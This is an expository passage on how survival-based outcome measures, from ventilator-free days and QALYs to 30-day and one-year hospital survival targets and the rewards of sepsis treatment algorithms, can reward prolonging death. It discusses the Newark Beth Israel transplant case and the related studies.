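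The measure can also favour the treatment with more deaths. Suppose 20% of patients die on treatment A and the survivors average 15 free days, while 25% die on treatment B and the survivors average 17. The overall averages are 12 for A and 12.75 for B. Some trials score death as −1, so that it ranks below every survivor's result. If the researchers then compare averages, B still scores higher, at 12.5 to 11.8. Death would have to score below −15 for A to score higher. If they compare only the order of the outcomes, scoring death as −1 has the same effect as scoring it as −1,000.

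The protocol for *Open-label randomized controlled trial of ultra-low tidal ventilation without extracorporeal circulation*, a trial in COVID-19 patients, compares every patient in one group with every patient in the other. A survivor always beats a patient who died, however bad the survivor's condition. Between two survivors, the one with more ventilator-free days wins, and two deaths are a tie. The group with more deaths can still win. For example, group A's patient might win 20% of pairs because group B's patient died, and group B's patient might win 15% because group A's died. If both patients survive in 60% of pairs, group B comes out ahead overall when its patients win more than about 54% of those, despite having more deaths.

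Stroke trials often use the modified Rankin Scale, which *Patient centered outcomes in stroke* describes as running from 0 for no symptoms to 5 for severe disability and 6 for death. The steps aren't equally important to patients. *Quality of Recovery From Acute Ischemic Stroke in ENCHANTED* describes a weighted version, usually based on EQ-5D values, that runs from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health. A common set of weights scores both grade 5 and death as 0. A treatment then gets no credit for preventing a death if the patient is left severely disabled, and it gets as much credit for preventing severe disability as for preventing a death if the patients recover equally well. The stroke survey suggests that many patients would agree with this ranking and that a large minority would strongly disagree.

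### The disability critique

Suppose two people will die without treatment and would live for 20 years with it, one in full health and the other with a disability that gives each year a weight of 0.7. Saving the first person brings 20 QALYs, and saving the second brings 14. Disability advocates object that this treats a disabled person's life as less worth saving, and that such weights come mostly from people who have never lived with the disability. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

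One reply is that health services use QALYs to compare treatments, not to choose between patients. NICE calculates one cost per QALY for everyone who would receive a drug, so two people with the same cancer get the same decision. This answers the objection in the cancer case, but not for a drug that extends the lives of people who all have the same disabling condition.

Another response is to use disabled people's own ratings, which are often higher. If the weight rises from 0.7 to 0.9, saving the disabled person's life brings 18 QALYs instead of 14. But curing the disability then brings only 2 QALYs over the 20 years instead of 6. The two figures always add up to 20, so changing the weight to raise the value of one treatment lowers the value of the other by the same amount.

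Some analysts avoid this trade-off by giving every added year of life the same weight for everyone, while still crediting improvements in quality. But the measure then gives the same score to a drug that adds five good years and one that adds five years of severe suffering, even if every patient would choose the first.

### Current practice in the UK

NICE switched to a new value set on 27 August 2026. Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, derived it from 1,200 interviews that used the composite method. It replaces values from the early 1990s. NICE had turned down an English value set published in between, because a review raised concerns about its data and modelling. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, compared all three using large household surveys:

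| Value set | Value of the worst state | Adults in England scoring below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 1997 | −0.594 | 1.5% |
| England, 2017 | −0.285 | 0.7% |
| UK, 2026 | −0.567 | 1.2% |

The first percentage comes from an earlier survey than the other two, and the surveys left out care homes, where more people may be in very poor health. The difference between the last two rows comes entirely from the value sets, because Cheng and colleagues applied both to the same answers. Ten years in the worst state counts as a loss of 2.85 QALYs under one and 5.67 under the other. The share of states below zero varies even more. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) reports that 5.1% of states are below zero in the English set, compared with over a third in the 1997 one.

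Before the switch, NICE commissioned a study of 39 past decisions, which were not a representative sample. The new values raised the total QALYs for patients in every appraisal, whichever treatment they received. As in the disability example, this tended to help treatments that extend life and hurt those that only improve it. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs. It rose by a median of 59% for drugs that improve quality of life without extending life, in conditions such as migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. A 59% rise would take a drug from the bottom of that range to almost £40,000.

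NICE gives extra weight to treatments for severe conditions, multiplying the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 when patients stand to lose a large amount of future health. It expects the new values to change this weighting in few cases. It acknowledges that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out because their treatments may look less cost-effective. It plans to address this through its committees' existing flexibility.

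## Survival targets that count who is alive on a set date

QALYs give some weight to how well a patient lives, but many hospital targets count only whether the patient is alive on a set date. That date is often one year after the operation for transplants and usually 30 days after for other surgery. Under a 30-day target, a death on day 29 counts against the hospital and a death on day 31 doesn't, regardless of the patient's condition or wishes.

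### The incentive before a cut-off

Suppose a hospital loses an amount D if a patient dies before the cut-off, and a patient who can't recover has a 1% chance of dying each day even with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment now, the hospital loses D for certain. If they continue, the patient has a 16% chance of reaching a cut-off 180 days away and a 74% chance of reaching one 30 days away. Continuing therefore saves the hospital 0.16D on average with the 180-day cut-off and 0.74D with the 30-day cut-off, minus the cost of the care.

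The incentive to keep the patient alive grows as the date approaches and disappears once it has passed, as it does for an agent that is penalized for dying before a time limit. The incentive is also the same whether the patient is recovering or in a state worse than death.

### Darryl Young

The best-documented case comes from Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported it in October 2019, using recordings of staff meetings, medical records and interviews.

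Darryl Young, a 61-year-old Navy veteran, received a new heart on 21 September 2018. He suffered brain damage during the operation and never woke up. When his name came up at a meeting the following April, the programme's director, Mark Zucker, replied, "Need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum." A federally funded registry was due to publish its next report on transplant survival that day. Zucker also cautioned the team against offering the family comfort care before September, a year after the operation. When a colleague asked whether the family had requested an end to treatment, Zucker said they hadn't and that the team had not raised the possibility.

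The programme had transplanted 38 hearts in 2018, and six of the patients had already died within a year. Its one-year survival rate was 84.2%, compared with 91.5% nationally. A seventh death would have lowered it to 81.6%. The rate had never been below 85.7% in the previous ten years.

With only 38 patients, each death moved the rate by 2.6 percentage points. If every patient had faced the national risk of 8.5%, there would still have been six or more deaths about 10% of the time, and seven or more about 4% of the time. One unconscious man's death could therefore turn a poor year into one that looked very unlikely to be bad luck.

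Zucker called the plan "very, very unethical, immoral" but practical, since the team would save nobody if the programme closed. He estimated that an improvement agreement with the federal regulator would cost $2 million. Intensive care cost more than $3,000 a day, so four more months came to at least $360,000. On those figures, keeping Young alive would save the hospital money if it lowered the chance of such an agreement by 18 percentage points or more. Closure would have cost far more. In July, Zucker told the team that the hospital's administration had decided to house Young indefinitely so that he wouldn't count as a death.

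Young's sister Andrea, whom he had chosen to make medical decisions for him, knew none of this. Doctors had treated him for a dangerous fungal infection by early March, but she only learned of it in late May, from a social worker. Nobody asked what she wanted for her brother until late July, ten months after the operation, and that conversation lasted about ten minutes. She asked the doctors to continue his usual care for the time being. Even after hearing the recordings, she wasn't sure about hospice care, though she was considering an order not to resuscitate him. A fully informed family might have kept him on life support anyway, but the staff took away their chance to decide.

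Three days before the anniversary, staff told Andrea Young that her brother was stable enough to consider a move to a long-term care facility. He never regained consciousness and died on 12 September 2022, nearly four years after the transplant, but he counts as a success in the one-year survival rate.

ProPublica found signs that the date had influenced the care of at least three other patients. One man went in for a routine biopsy two weeks before his anniversary, and doctors admitted him because of high pressure in his heart. Three people familiar with the case said he was soon well enough to leave, but according to his record he would stay until 27 May "to hit his one year anniversary". A surgeon recalled a lung patient who stayed until day 366, went to a rehabilitation centre and died the same day.

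### The regulator, the hospital and the courts

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, investigated after the articles appeared. In December 2019 it found that the transplant programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", its most serious category of violation. According to ProPublica, three heart patients had suffered brain damage within seven months. After the first case, the hospital's review had recommended checking how staff monitored blood pressure during surgery, but CMS found no evidence that anyone had done so. The third patient was Young, whose doctors had recorded that his prognosis was poor. CMS found no evidence that they had told his family.

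The low survival rate had therefore reflected a real problem. By keeping Young alive to improve that rate, the team was also hiding evidence of a fault that had injured him.

The hospital disputed some of the findings and argued that the inspectors lacked the expertise to explain patients' outcomes. Within days it submitted corrections that were enough to lift the "immediate jeopardy" label, and it later carried out the rest of its plans. Staff who review the quality of transplants now report to hospital management instead of the programme's leaders. This safeguard is limited if management had approved the plan for Young, as Zucker told the team.

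Zucker went on leave and left the hospital a year later by mutual agreement. By then the hospital had hired outside lawyers. According to ProPublica (2020), they concluded that Young's care was not unethical and that concerns about survival rates had not affected it. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the recordings, although the hospital says that selected excerpts distort long medical discussions. Zucker said in a press release published by Insider NJ that nobody ever took adverse action over his staff privileges.

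ProPublica reported that the FBI looked into possible insurance fraud, according to people the FBI contacted, and that New Jersey's medical board opened its own inquiry. Neither outcome seems to be public. In 2024 Andrea Young sued the hospital and members of the medical team for malpractice. The suit alleges that very low blood pressure during surgery caused the brain damage and that nobody asked the patient about his wishes when he was admitted. The defendants had not yet answered the suit in court when *A Hospital Kept a Brain-Damaged Patient on Life Support to Boost Statistics* (Chen, 2024) described it, and no ruling or settlement seems to have become public since.

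The programme is still open but smaller. NBI Foundation's *2025 Donor Impact Report* (2025) lists 18 heart transplants. For transplants between January 2021 and June 2023, the programme's one-year survival was again below the national average, according to ProPublica.

### The federal rule behind the rate

The survival rate mattered to transplant programmes because of standards that CMS introduced in 2007, after several transplant disasters. In one, a teenage girl received a heart and lungs of the wrong blood type. CMS calculated an expected survival rate for each programme and could audit any that fell too far below it. If an audit found serious problems, CMS could stop paying for transplants there. Many private insurers pay only for transplants at Medicare-approved programmes, so losing approval could force a programme to close.

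Over roughly a decade, CMS used this power to end Medicare funding for more than 20 programmes, most of which shut down. Another 40 signed improvement agreements like the one Zucker feared.

In September 2019, the month of Young's anniversary, the government finalized a rule that relaxed these requirements. From that November, programmes could be paid by Medicare without submitting outcome data to CMS. CMS said it would still monitor quality and investigate complaints, and the registry kept publishing one-year survival rates. A poor rate can still damage a programme's reputation, but it threatens its funding less directly than before.

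### Do deaths rise after day 30?

If many hospitals delay the withdrawal of treatment until a target date has passed, deaths should rise just after it. In *Temporal changes in survival after cardiac surgery*, Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014) looked for such a change and found that the pattern of deaths shifted at day 6 and day 30. The shift at day 6 has a plausible medical explanation, since by then most patients are either recovering routinely or have complications. They found no clear medical reason for the abrupt rise at day 30, and suggested that doctors might be responding to the 30-day measure.

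They also cautioned that their analysis couldn't establish the cause. The timing is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the second shift runs from day 20 to day 35. A rise that began on day 20 would be evidence against strategic delay, because such delay should reduce deaths in the last days before the cut-off.

Later studies found no such rise. Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample*, analysed 1.7 million surgical admissions at 158 US hospitals in 2010 and 2011. They compared each hospital's death rate on days 26 to 30 with its rate on days 31 to 35. No hospital had a statistically significant increase.

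That result is weaker than it looks. The test seems to have compared five daily death rates with five others at each hospital. Ten values can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways. Even if every later rate was higher than every earlier one, the test's p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a pattern, couldn't fall below 2/252, or about 0.008. Qiu and colleagues required a p-value of 0.00029 because they were testing so many hospitals. If the test worked this way, no hospital could have met that threshold, even if its doctors were clearly waiting for day 31.

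The other evidence is a survival curve for all 158 hospitals combined, which shows no visible drop after day 30. This makes a large effect across all surgery unlikely. But the data didn't identify the type of operation, so an effect confined to heart surgery could be hidden. The data also left out deaths after patients moved elsewhere.

A 2017 study by Hua and colleagues, which Qiu and colleagues summarize, is a more direct check on Maxwell and colleagues' suspicion. It examined coronary bypass patients in New York and Massachusetts, which publish surgical results, and found no evidence of extra deaths immediately after day 30.

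The studies don't show that hospitals in general delay deaths past day 30, but they don't contradict the Newark recordings either. Newark's doctors believed that one more death could close their programme, while most surgeons who exceed a 30-day benchmark face a worse ranking. A few patients a year kept alive to meet a target wouldn't show up in national data.

### Deaths that move for tax reasons

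Economists have found stronger evidence in inheritance tax data that dates of death respond to money. When a tax changes on a set date, dying a few days earlier or later can change how much the heirs receive.

Kopczuk and Slemrod (2003), in *Dying to Save Taxes*, used US estate-tax returns to study deaths around changes in the tax. Among people who died within two weeks of a change, each $10,000 of potential tax savings (in 2000 dollars) raised the probability of dying on the lower-tax side of the date by 1.6%. In *Did the Death of Australian Inheritance Taxes Affect Deaths?*, Gans and Leigh (2006) studied a larger change, Australia's abolition of its federal inheritance tax in 1979. They used daily death counts to estimate that about 50 deaths moved from the week before the abolition to the week after. That was more than half of the people whose estates would have owed the tax.

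Both pairs of economists admit they can't rule out false reporting. A family might persuade a doctor to write a later date on a certificate, or relatives and doctors might actually keep the person alive for a few more days. Either would reduce recorded deaths before the change and increase them after it, so the counts can't distinguish them. The difference matters greatly to the dying person, because extra days of intensive treatment, unlike a false date, may cause a great deal of suffering.

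Even if the timing of the deaths really changed, the comparison with hospitals is imperfect. Someone who wants to leave more to their children may be glad to stay alive until the tax ends, whereas Young had nothing to gain from his programme's survival rate.

### Refusing to operate

A surgeon can also protect a survival rate by turning down patients who are likely to die. Those patients may get too little treatment, whereas patients whose doctors delay the withdrawal of care get more than they may want.

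Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of dying if a surgeon operates and an 80% chance otherwise. Operating cuts the risk of death by more than half, but it adds an expected 0.3 deaths to the surgeon's record, while refusing adds none because the figures only include patients who had the operation. Most published measures try to correct for this by comparing actual deaths with the number expected for patients of the same age and health. If the formula predicts a 30% risk for this patient, operating carries no expected penalty. If it leaves out something the surgeon can see and predicts 10%, operating still adds an expected 0.2 deaths beyond the number predicted.

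There is more evidence for this kind of gaming than for delay. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support in Patients with Cardiogenic Shock* reports that in states that publish results, people whose hearts are failing after a heart attack are less likely to have a blocked artery reopened. ProPublica reports that some transplant centres have turned down very sick patients or rejected imperfect organs that might have been usable.

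Surgeons' caution about operating on high-risk patients can do good as well as harm. Shahian (2017) lists four possible consequences. Two are harmful: some patients miss out on treatment, and surgeons innovate less. The other two are useful, because surgeons avoid futile operations and the riskiest patients go to the teams best able to treat them. Researchers can't tell these effects apart just by counting refusals. They would also need to know what happened to the patients who were refused.

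Patients who want an operation but also want limits on later treatment can worsen a surgeon's survival figures. *Failure-to-Pursue Rescue* (Scarborough, Pappas and colleagues, 2012) matched emergency surgery patients aged 65 or older who had a do-not-resuscitate order with similar patients who didn't. Major complications were about equally common, at 42% and 40%. But 37% of those with an order died within 30 days, compared with 22% of the others, and they were less likely to have a second operation. The researchers suspect that these patients were more reluctant to accept aggressive treatment when something went wrong. If so, a hospital that respected their wishes would look worse unless the formula allowed for such orders.

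Surveys suggest that surgeons notice these targets. *Beyond 30-Day Mortality* (Schwarze, Brasel and Mosenthal, 2014) reports that surgeons who worried about published results were more likely to decline to operate on patients who wanted limits on life support, and more likely to refuse to withdraw life support after an operation. The second finding is some evidence that surgeons also delay withdrawing life support, although it relies on their own reports.

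### The case for survival targets

Most people who have heart surgery want to live much longer than 30 days, and a hospital where too many of them die should explain why. New York began publishing heart surgery results in 1989 after data showed large differences between surgeons. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes how an inquiry in Britain into years of excess deaths among children who had heart surgery in Bristol led to similar demands for published results.

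Survival is often better when results are published. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* reviewed 22 studies of public reporting and deaths, nearly all of which covered heart patients. Twelve found a benefit, seven found no significant effect, two had mixed results and one found harm.

Massachusetts is one of the stronger examples. Shahian, Torchiana and colleagues (2019) compared its 14 non-federal heart surgery programmes, all of which had to report their results, with programmes in the rest of the country from 2003 to 2014. After adjustment for patients' predicted risk, the odds of dying within 30 days were 21% lower in Massachusetts, according to Healio (2018). The number of bypass operations also fell less there than elsewhere, which suggests that surgeons were not turning many patients away. But Shahian and colleagues describe the evidence on risk aversion as conflicting,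 and their study can't show that reporting caused the better results.

In California, deaths after bypass surgery were 26.5% lower in 2006 than in 2003, after hospitals' results became public. *ATS*, a Cardiovascular Business news report on the study, adds that the number of operations fell by 27% while the mix of patients stayed similar. The study's leader saw no sign that high-risk patients had lost access to surgery.

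In the review, deaths in hospital fell for most conditions after hospitals' results became public, but deaths soon after discharge rose. If a measure counts only deaths in hospital, a falling rate may partly mean that patients are dying elsewhere.

### Proposed repairs

In 2014 doctors and hospitals appealed against two national measures of deaths after bypass surgery. In letters collected in Winkler, Lyzenga and colleagues (2015), *Appeals on CABG Surgery Measures*, they warned that surgeons would keep patients alive until day 31 and only then discuss comfort care.

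The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, which designed one of the measures, replied that its rule removes this incentive. The rule counts every death before the patient leaves hospital, however late, as well as deaths at home within 30 days, so a surgeon gains nothing by keeping a dying patient in a hospital bed until day 31. A surgeon could still gain by keeping the patient alive past day 30 and then moving them to a nursing facility, and the rule doesn't address refusals to operate. Medicare's measure keeps the fixed 30-day limit, which its designers consider fairer because some hospitals can transfer patients more easily than others.

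Another option is to count deaths for longer. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator for gastrointestinal cancer surgeries* found that in Japan a 30-day limit captured only 39% to 53% of the deaths that surgery caused, depending on the operation, while a limit of 120 to 150 days captured at least 90%. A longer limit doesn't necessarily change which hospitals look bad. Mittel, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that a 90-day limit did not change the assessment of New York's bypass surgery programmes. A longer limit also only postpones the cut-off. Newark's limit was a full year, which gave the team a reason to keep Young alive for months.

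Schwarze, Brasel and Mosenthal suggest reporting survival at several dates, such as 60 days and six months, so that no single date matters as much. Taken to its limit, this would mean scoring each patient by the share of the year they survived. Four more months of life for Young would then have raised the programme's average by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for getting him past the anniversary under the one-year target. But every extra day would still have counted in the hospital's favour, just as an agent with a constant positive reward gains from every step it survives.

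They also want hospitals to report what happens to survivors. One liver patient might go home after five days, while another spends two weeks on a ventilator, leaves on day 33 with a tube in the throat, and goes to a long-term hospital. A 30-day survival rate counts both equally as survivors. They would also stop using the death rate to judge the quality of operations meant only to relieve symptoms, and would report whether the symptoms improved instead. Medicare's designers answered that hospitals didn't routinely collect patients' own reports of their health, and that measuring deaths did more good than measuring nothing.

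A simpler rule would exclude patients who had chosen comfort care, but it would give hospitals a reason to apply that label freely. Qiu and colleagues describe a steep rise between 2006 and 2013 in the share of deaths that British hospitals recorded under palliative care, and interpret it as an attempt by the hospitals to improve their ratings. Some of the rise may reflect better care for the dying.

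The Society of Thoracic Surgeons expected hospital ethics committees to catch doctors who wait until day 31. Newark had an ethics consultation team and a complaint hotline, but CMS found that neither had received any reports about the transplant patients.

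## Treatment policies trained to avoid death

Survival can also be the reward for a program that recommends treatment. Researchers have built many such programs for sepsis, a condition in which the response to an infection damages the patient's organs. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids through a drip and with *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree on how much of each to give. The programs learn from the records of patients whom doctors have already treated, because they can't be allowed to experiment on people who are very ill.

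### The AI Clinician

The best-known of these systems is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. It learns as follows:

1. It divides each patient's record, which covers up to three days around the start of sepsis, into four-hour steps.
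2. It uses 48 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and blood test results, to sort patients into 750 states.
3. It treats each combination of five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor as an action, which makes 25 actions.
4. It counts how often each action led from one state to another, ignoring changes that it saw fewer than five times.
5. It ends each record with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive 90 days later and −100 if not. All other rewards are 0.

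From these counts it works out the policy with the highest expected return, using a discount factor of 0.99. The penalty for a death therefore shrinks as the death comes later. The last column shows a discount factor of 0.95 for comparison:

| End of the record | Penalty at γ = 0.99 | Penalty at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 day (6 steps) | −94 | −74 |
| After 2 days (12 steps) | −89 | −54 |
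| After 3 days (18 steps) | −83 | −40 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a certain death from the first day to the third gains about 11 points. Saving a life gains nearly 200 points, so the delay counts for as much as raising a patient's chance of survival by about 6 percentage points. Any pain during those two days doesn't reduce the total, because every reward before the last is 0.

The number of steps also depends on the length of the record rather than how long the patient lives. A patient who leaves intensive care and dies at home on day 60 gets −100 at the end of a three-day record. Any patient alive on day 90 gets +100, even if they are unconscious on a ventilator or did not want the treatment.

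Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, defend the choice of 90-day survival as the target by citing evidence that treatments can improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels and still worsen long-term survival. This is a good reason to prefer survival to blood pressure, but it doesn't justify leaving out disability or the patient's wishes.

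### Other rewards

Some systems reward better organ function during treatment. *medDreamer* (2025) gives a reward for survival at the end and also rewards changes in lactate, a sign of poor circulation, and in the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. The last SOFA score therefore acts as an extra terminal value, like the leftover potential in reward shaping.

*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds its sepsis reward from SOFA, which it calls more suitable than a reward for the final outcome alone. But part of the SOFA score is based on the vasopressor dose, so a program can improve that part by lowering the dose, even if the patient is no better.

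Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, proposes maximizing the probability that the patient leaves intensive care alive. In this method, called RL4S, a separate model estimates h, the chance that the patient dies within the next hour. Leaving alive is worth 1, death is worth 0, and any other state is worth

(1 − h) × the expected value of the next state.

The chance of surviving the hour replaces the discount factor. A patient who faces a 2% risk of death in each of the next ten hours and is then discharged has a value of 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. If a patient can't recover, every treatment has a value of 0 however long it delays death, so the incentive to delay disappears. A designer could get much the same result by setting the discount factor to 1 and giving a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death.

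*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* trains two models without discounting. The first gets −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its value for a treatment is minus the lowest probability of death that doctors could achieve after giving it. The second gets +1 when a patient recovers, so its value is the highest probability of recovery they could achieve. In a *dead-end*, a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do, the first model's value is −1 for every treatment.

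The method is meant to keep patients out of dead-ends. If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to one, a policy should choose it at most 20% of the time. Once a patient is in a dead-end, the same rule limits every treatment to 0%, including the option of giving neither drug. No policy can satisfy that, so the method can identify a dying patient but can't be used to choose what to do next.

These are the results for a patient who can't recover:

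| Reward | Value of a treatment | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| ±100 for survival or death, γ = 0.99 | −100 × 0.99ⁿ, if death comes after n steps | Delay death as long as possible |
| Organ function at each step | Depends on the scores | Keep the organ scores low |
| Probability of leaving alive (RL4S) | 0 | None |
| Dead-end models | −1 for death, 0 for recovery | None, but doctors get a warning |

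When every treatment has the same value, the program's choice depends on small errors in its estimates. The reward doesn't favor the most comfortable treatment.

### What the programs recommend for dying patients

An incentive in a reward formula may have little effect on what a program recommends, and a recommendation affects a patient only if a doctor follows it. Researchers have tested these policies on old records or in simulations, so there is no evidence that any of them has prolonged a patient's death. In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

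Nanayakkara compared what RL4S and a standard program recommended near death. The standard program got a reward of +1 when a patient left intensive care alive and −1 when a patient died. For patients who died, it recommended vasopressors more often as death approached. Doctors gave them less often, and RL4S also recommended them less often.

An incentive to delay death could produce that rise, but it probably isn't the main cause. The discount factor was 0.999 per hour, so delaying death by a day reduced the penalty by only 2.4%. The standard program also gave most of these patients high values in their last 24 hours, as though they were likely to survive.

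Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, found similar optimism when they rebuilt the AI Clinician and compared its predictions with doctors' notes. One patient had advanced lung cancer and died of respiratory failure. The patient survived in all five futures that the model simulated from the first recorded state. The notes described the tumour, but the model's states did not include it.

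Another patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Patients were in the same state 632 times in the training data, and doctors most often gave them 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, a combination doctors had chosen only six times. In most of the model's simulations, this patient left intensive care while still on the vasopressor, which makes no medical sense. A program with such errors might treat a dying patient aggressively even if its reward gave it no incentive to delay death.

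### Deaths after a decision to stop treatment

Many patients in intensive care die after they or their families decide to stop treatment. The record shows that the drugs stopped and the patient died, and the program scores the death like any other.

Suppose doctors stop vasopressors for 30 patients who look alike in the data. Twenty are recovering, and they survive. The families of the other ten have chosen comfort care, and those patients die. The program learns that stopping the drug carries a one-in-three risk of death, and may leave recovering patients on it too long.

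Komorowski and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2018 by leaving out patients whose treatment had probably been withdrawn. They excluded anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours. This rule misses patients who came off a ventilator but never received vasopressors, and those who lived more than a day after treatment stopped.

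The exclusion can also make vasopressors look safer than they are. If 40 of 100 patients on these drugs die, ten of them after doctors withdraw treatment, excluding those ten lowers the death rate from 40% to 33%. But if doctors stopped because the treatment had failed, 40% is the better estimate. The exclusion also leaves the program without examples of patients for whom comfort care was the right choice.

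The dead-end models include patients whose treatment was stopped. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* counts disconnecting life support, or a patient's request to stop treatment, as a death. This makes the reasoning partly circular. If doctors usually stop treating patients in a certain state, nearly all of those patients die, and the state looks like a dead-end even if some of them could have recovered. The paper cites a doctor's note about moving a patient to "comfort measures only" as confirmation that dead-ends exist, but the note shows only that the doctors had lost hope.

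The paper warns against denying anyone treatment based on its flags alone, and its results support the warning. In the test data, 33% of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. But there were over nine times as many survivors, so about one in eight of the patients who had a red flag for that long lived.

A designer could instead handle a decision to stop treatment like a time limit, by ending the patient's record at the decision and bootstrapping from the estimated value for similar patients whose treatment continued. The patient's death then wouldn't count against the last dose. This would require hospitals to record when and why treatment stopped, and the data to include enough similar patients who continued treatment.

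### Judging a policy from old records

To estimate how well an untried policy would do, researchers usually give more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy recommends. This method, *importance sampling*, quickly runs short of data. If doctors have a two-thirds chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, independently of the other steps, they agree at all 20 steps for only about 3 patients in 10,000. Komorowski and colleagues had 3,417 patients in their first test set, so about one would match at every step. They softened the policy so that partial matches also counted, but close matches still dominate the result.

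By this method, the AI Clinician scored 84.5 at the 128 hospitals, and the doctors scored 56.9. The AI Clinician's score is hard to believe. If records there averaged 14.5 steps, as they did in Boston, a policy that saved everyone would score only about 86. On the same assumption, the doctors' score corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the actual 16%, while the AI Clinician's score corresponds to a rate of about 1%.

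*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar overestimate from a model of how patients respond to treatment. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, a policy that saved every patient would score about 50. The model gave the learned policy about 70, which amounts to predicting no deaths and much shorter stays.

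They also found that learned policies tended to give the sickest patients very little treatment. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm's estimates suggested that something doctors had rarely tried might work better. The recommendations were also unstable. When the team repeated a simple method of sorting patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments.

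Critics of the AI Clinician noted that never giving either drug also scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that importance sampling evaluates such a policy only on patients who received neither drug, who are the healthiest. They added that their own policy is very different, since it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. They thus show that the AI Clinician isn't a no-treatment policy, but they also concede that importance sampling can give a high score to a policy no doctor would use.

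Researchers can test a policy directly by running it in a simulator. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag in which a sepsis policy scored well under importance sampling but did badly when they ran it in the simulator that had produced the data.

### Vasopressin timing in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent recent study is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), which examines when patients already on one vasopressor, norepinephrine, should start a second, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients elsewhere. The program's reward combines death in hospital with lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and the norepinephrine dose.

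The program would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients, compared with 31% under their doctors, and usually at a lower norepinephrine dose. When doctors acted as the program recommended, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower. However, the association with survival was no longer statistically significant when the team gave all parts of the reward equal weight, or when it lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95.

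OVISS uses the same discount factor as the AI Clinician but steps of one hour instead of four. Delaying a death by a day therefore reduces its penalty by about 21%, compared with 6% for the AI Clinician. Because the penalty applies only to deaths in hospital, a patient who leaves for a hospice counts as a survivor.

Decisions to limit treatment may also explain some of the benefit. A patient whose family has declined further drugs probably won't get vasopressin and will probably die. Since the program recommends vasopressin for nearly everyone, such a death usually counts as one where the doctors disagreed with it. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured variable would have to be associated with both disagreement and death by a factor of about 1.46 to explain the whole result. A decision against further treatment could be associated that strongly with both, and the main article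 doesn't mention excluding these patients.

Other doctors have been cautious. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, points out that the benefit is larger than randomized trials suggest. In those trials, vasopressin and similar drugs reduced deaths by about 5%, a result compatible with no effect. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

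A randomized trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho should provide better evidence. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, it compares starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors is low with starting it when that dose is four times as high. The trial doesn't test the program itself, and its main outcome is death within 28 days.

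The main OVISS article lists no reward for comfort or for following a patient's wishes, and the AI Clinician, medDreamer and RL4S have none either. OVISS also had no data on survivors' later ability to think or look after themselves.

Programs like these can influence doctors' treatment choices, at least in written cases. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians descriptions of difficult cases. Their program recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death in hospital. Physicians who saw its recommendation chose that treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% for physicians without advice. The shift was about as large when the advice was poor.

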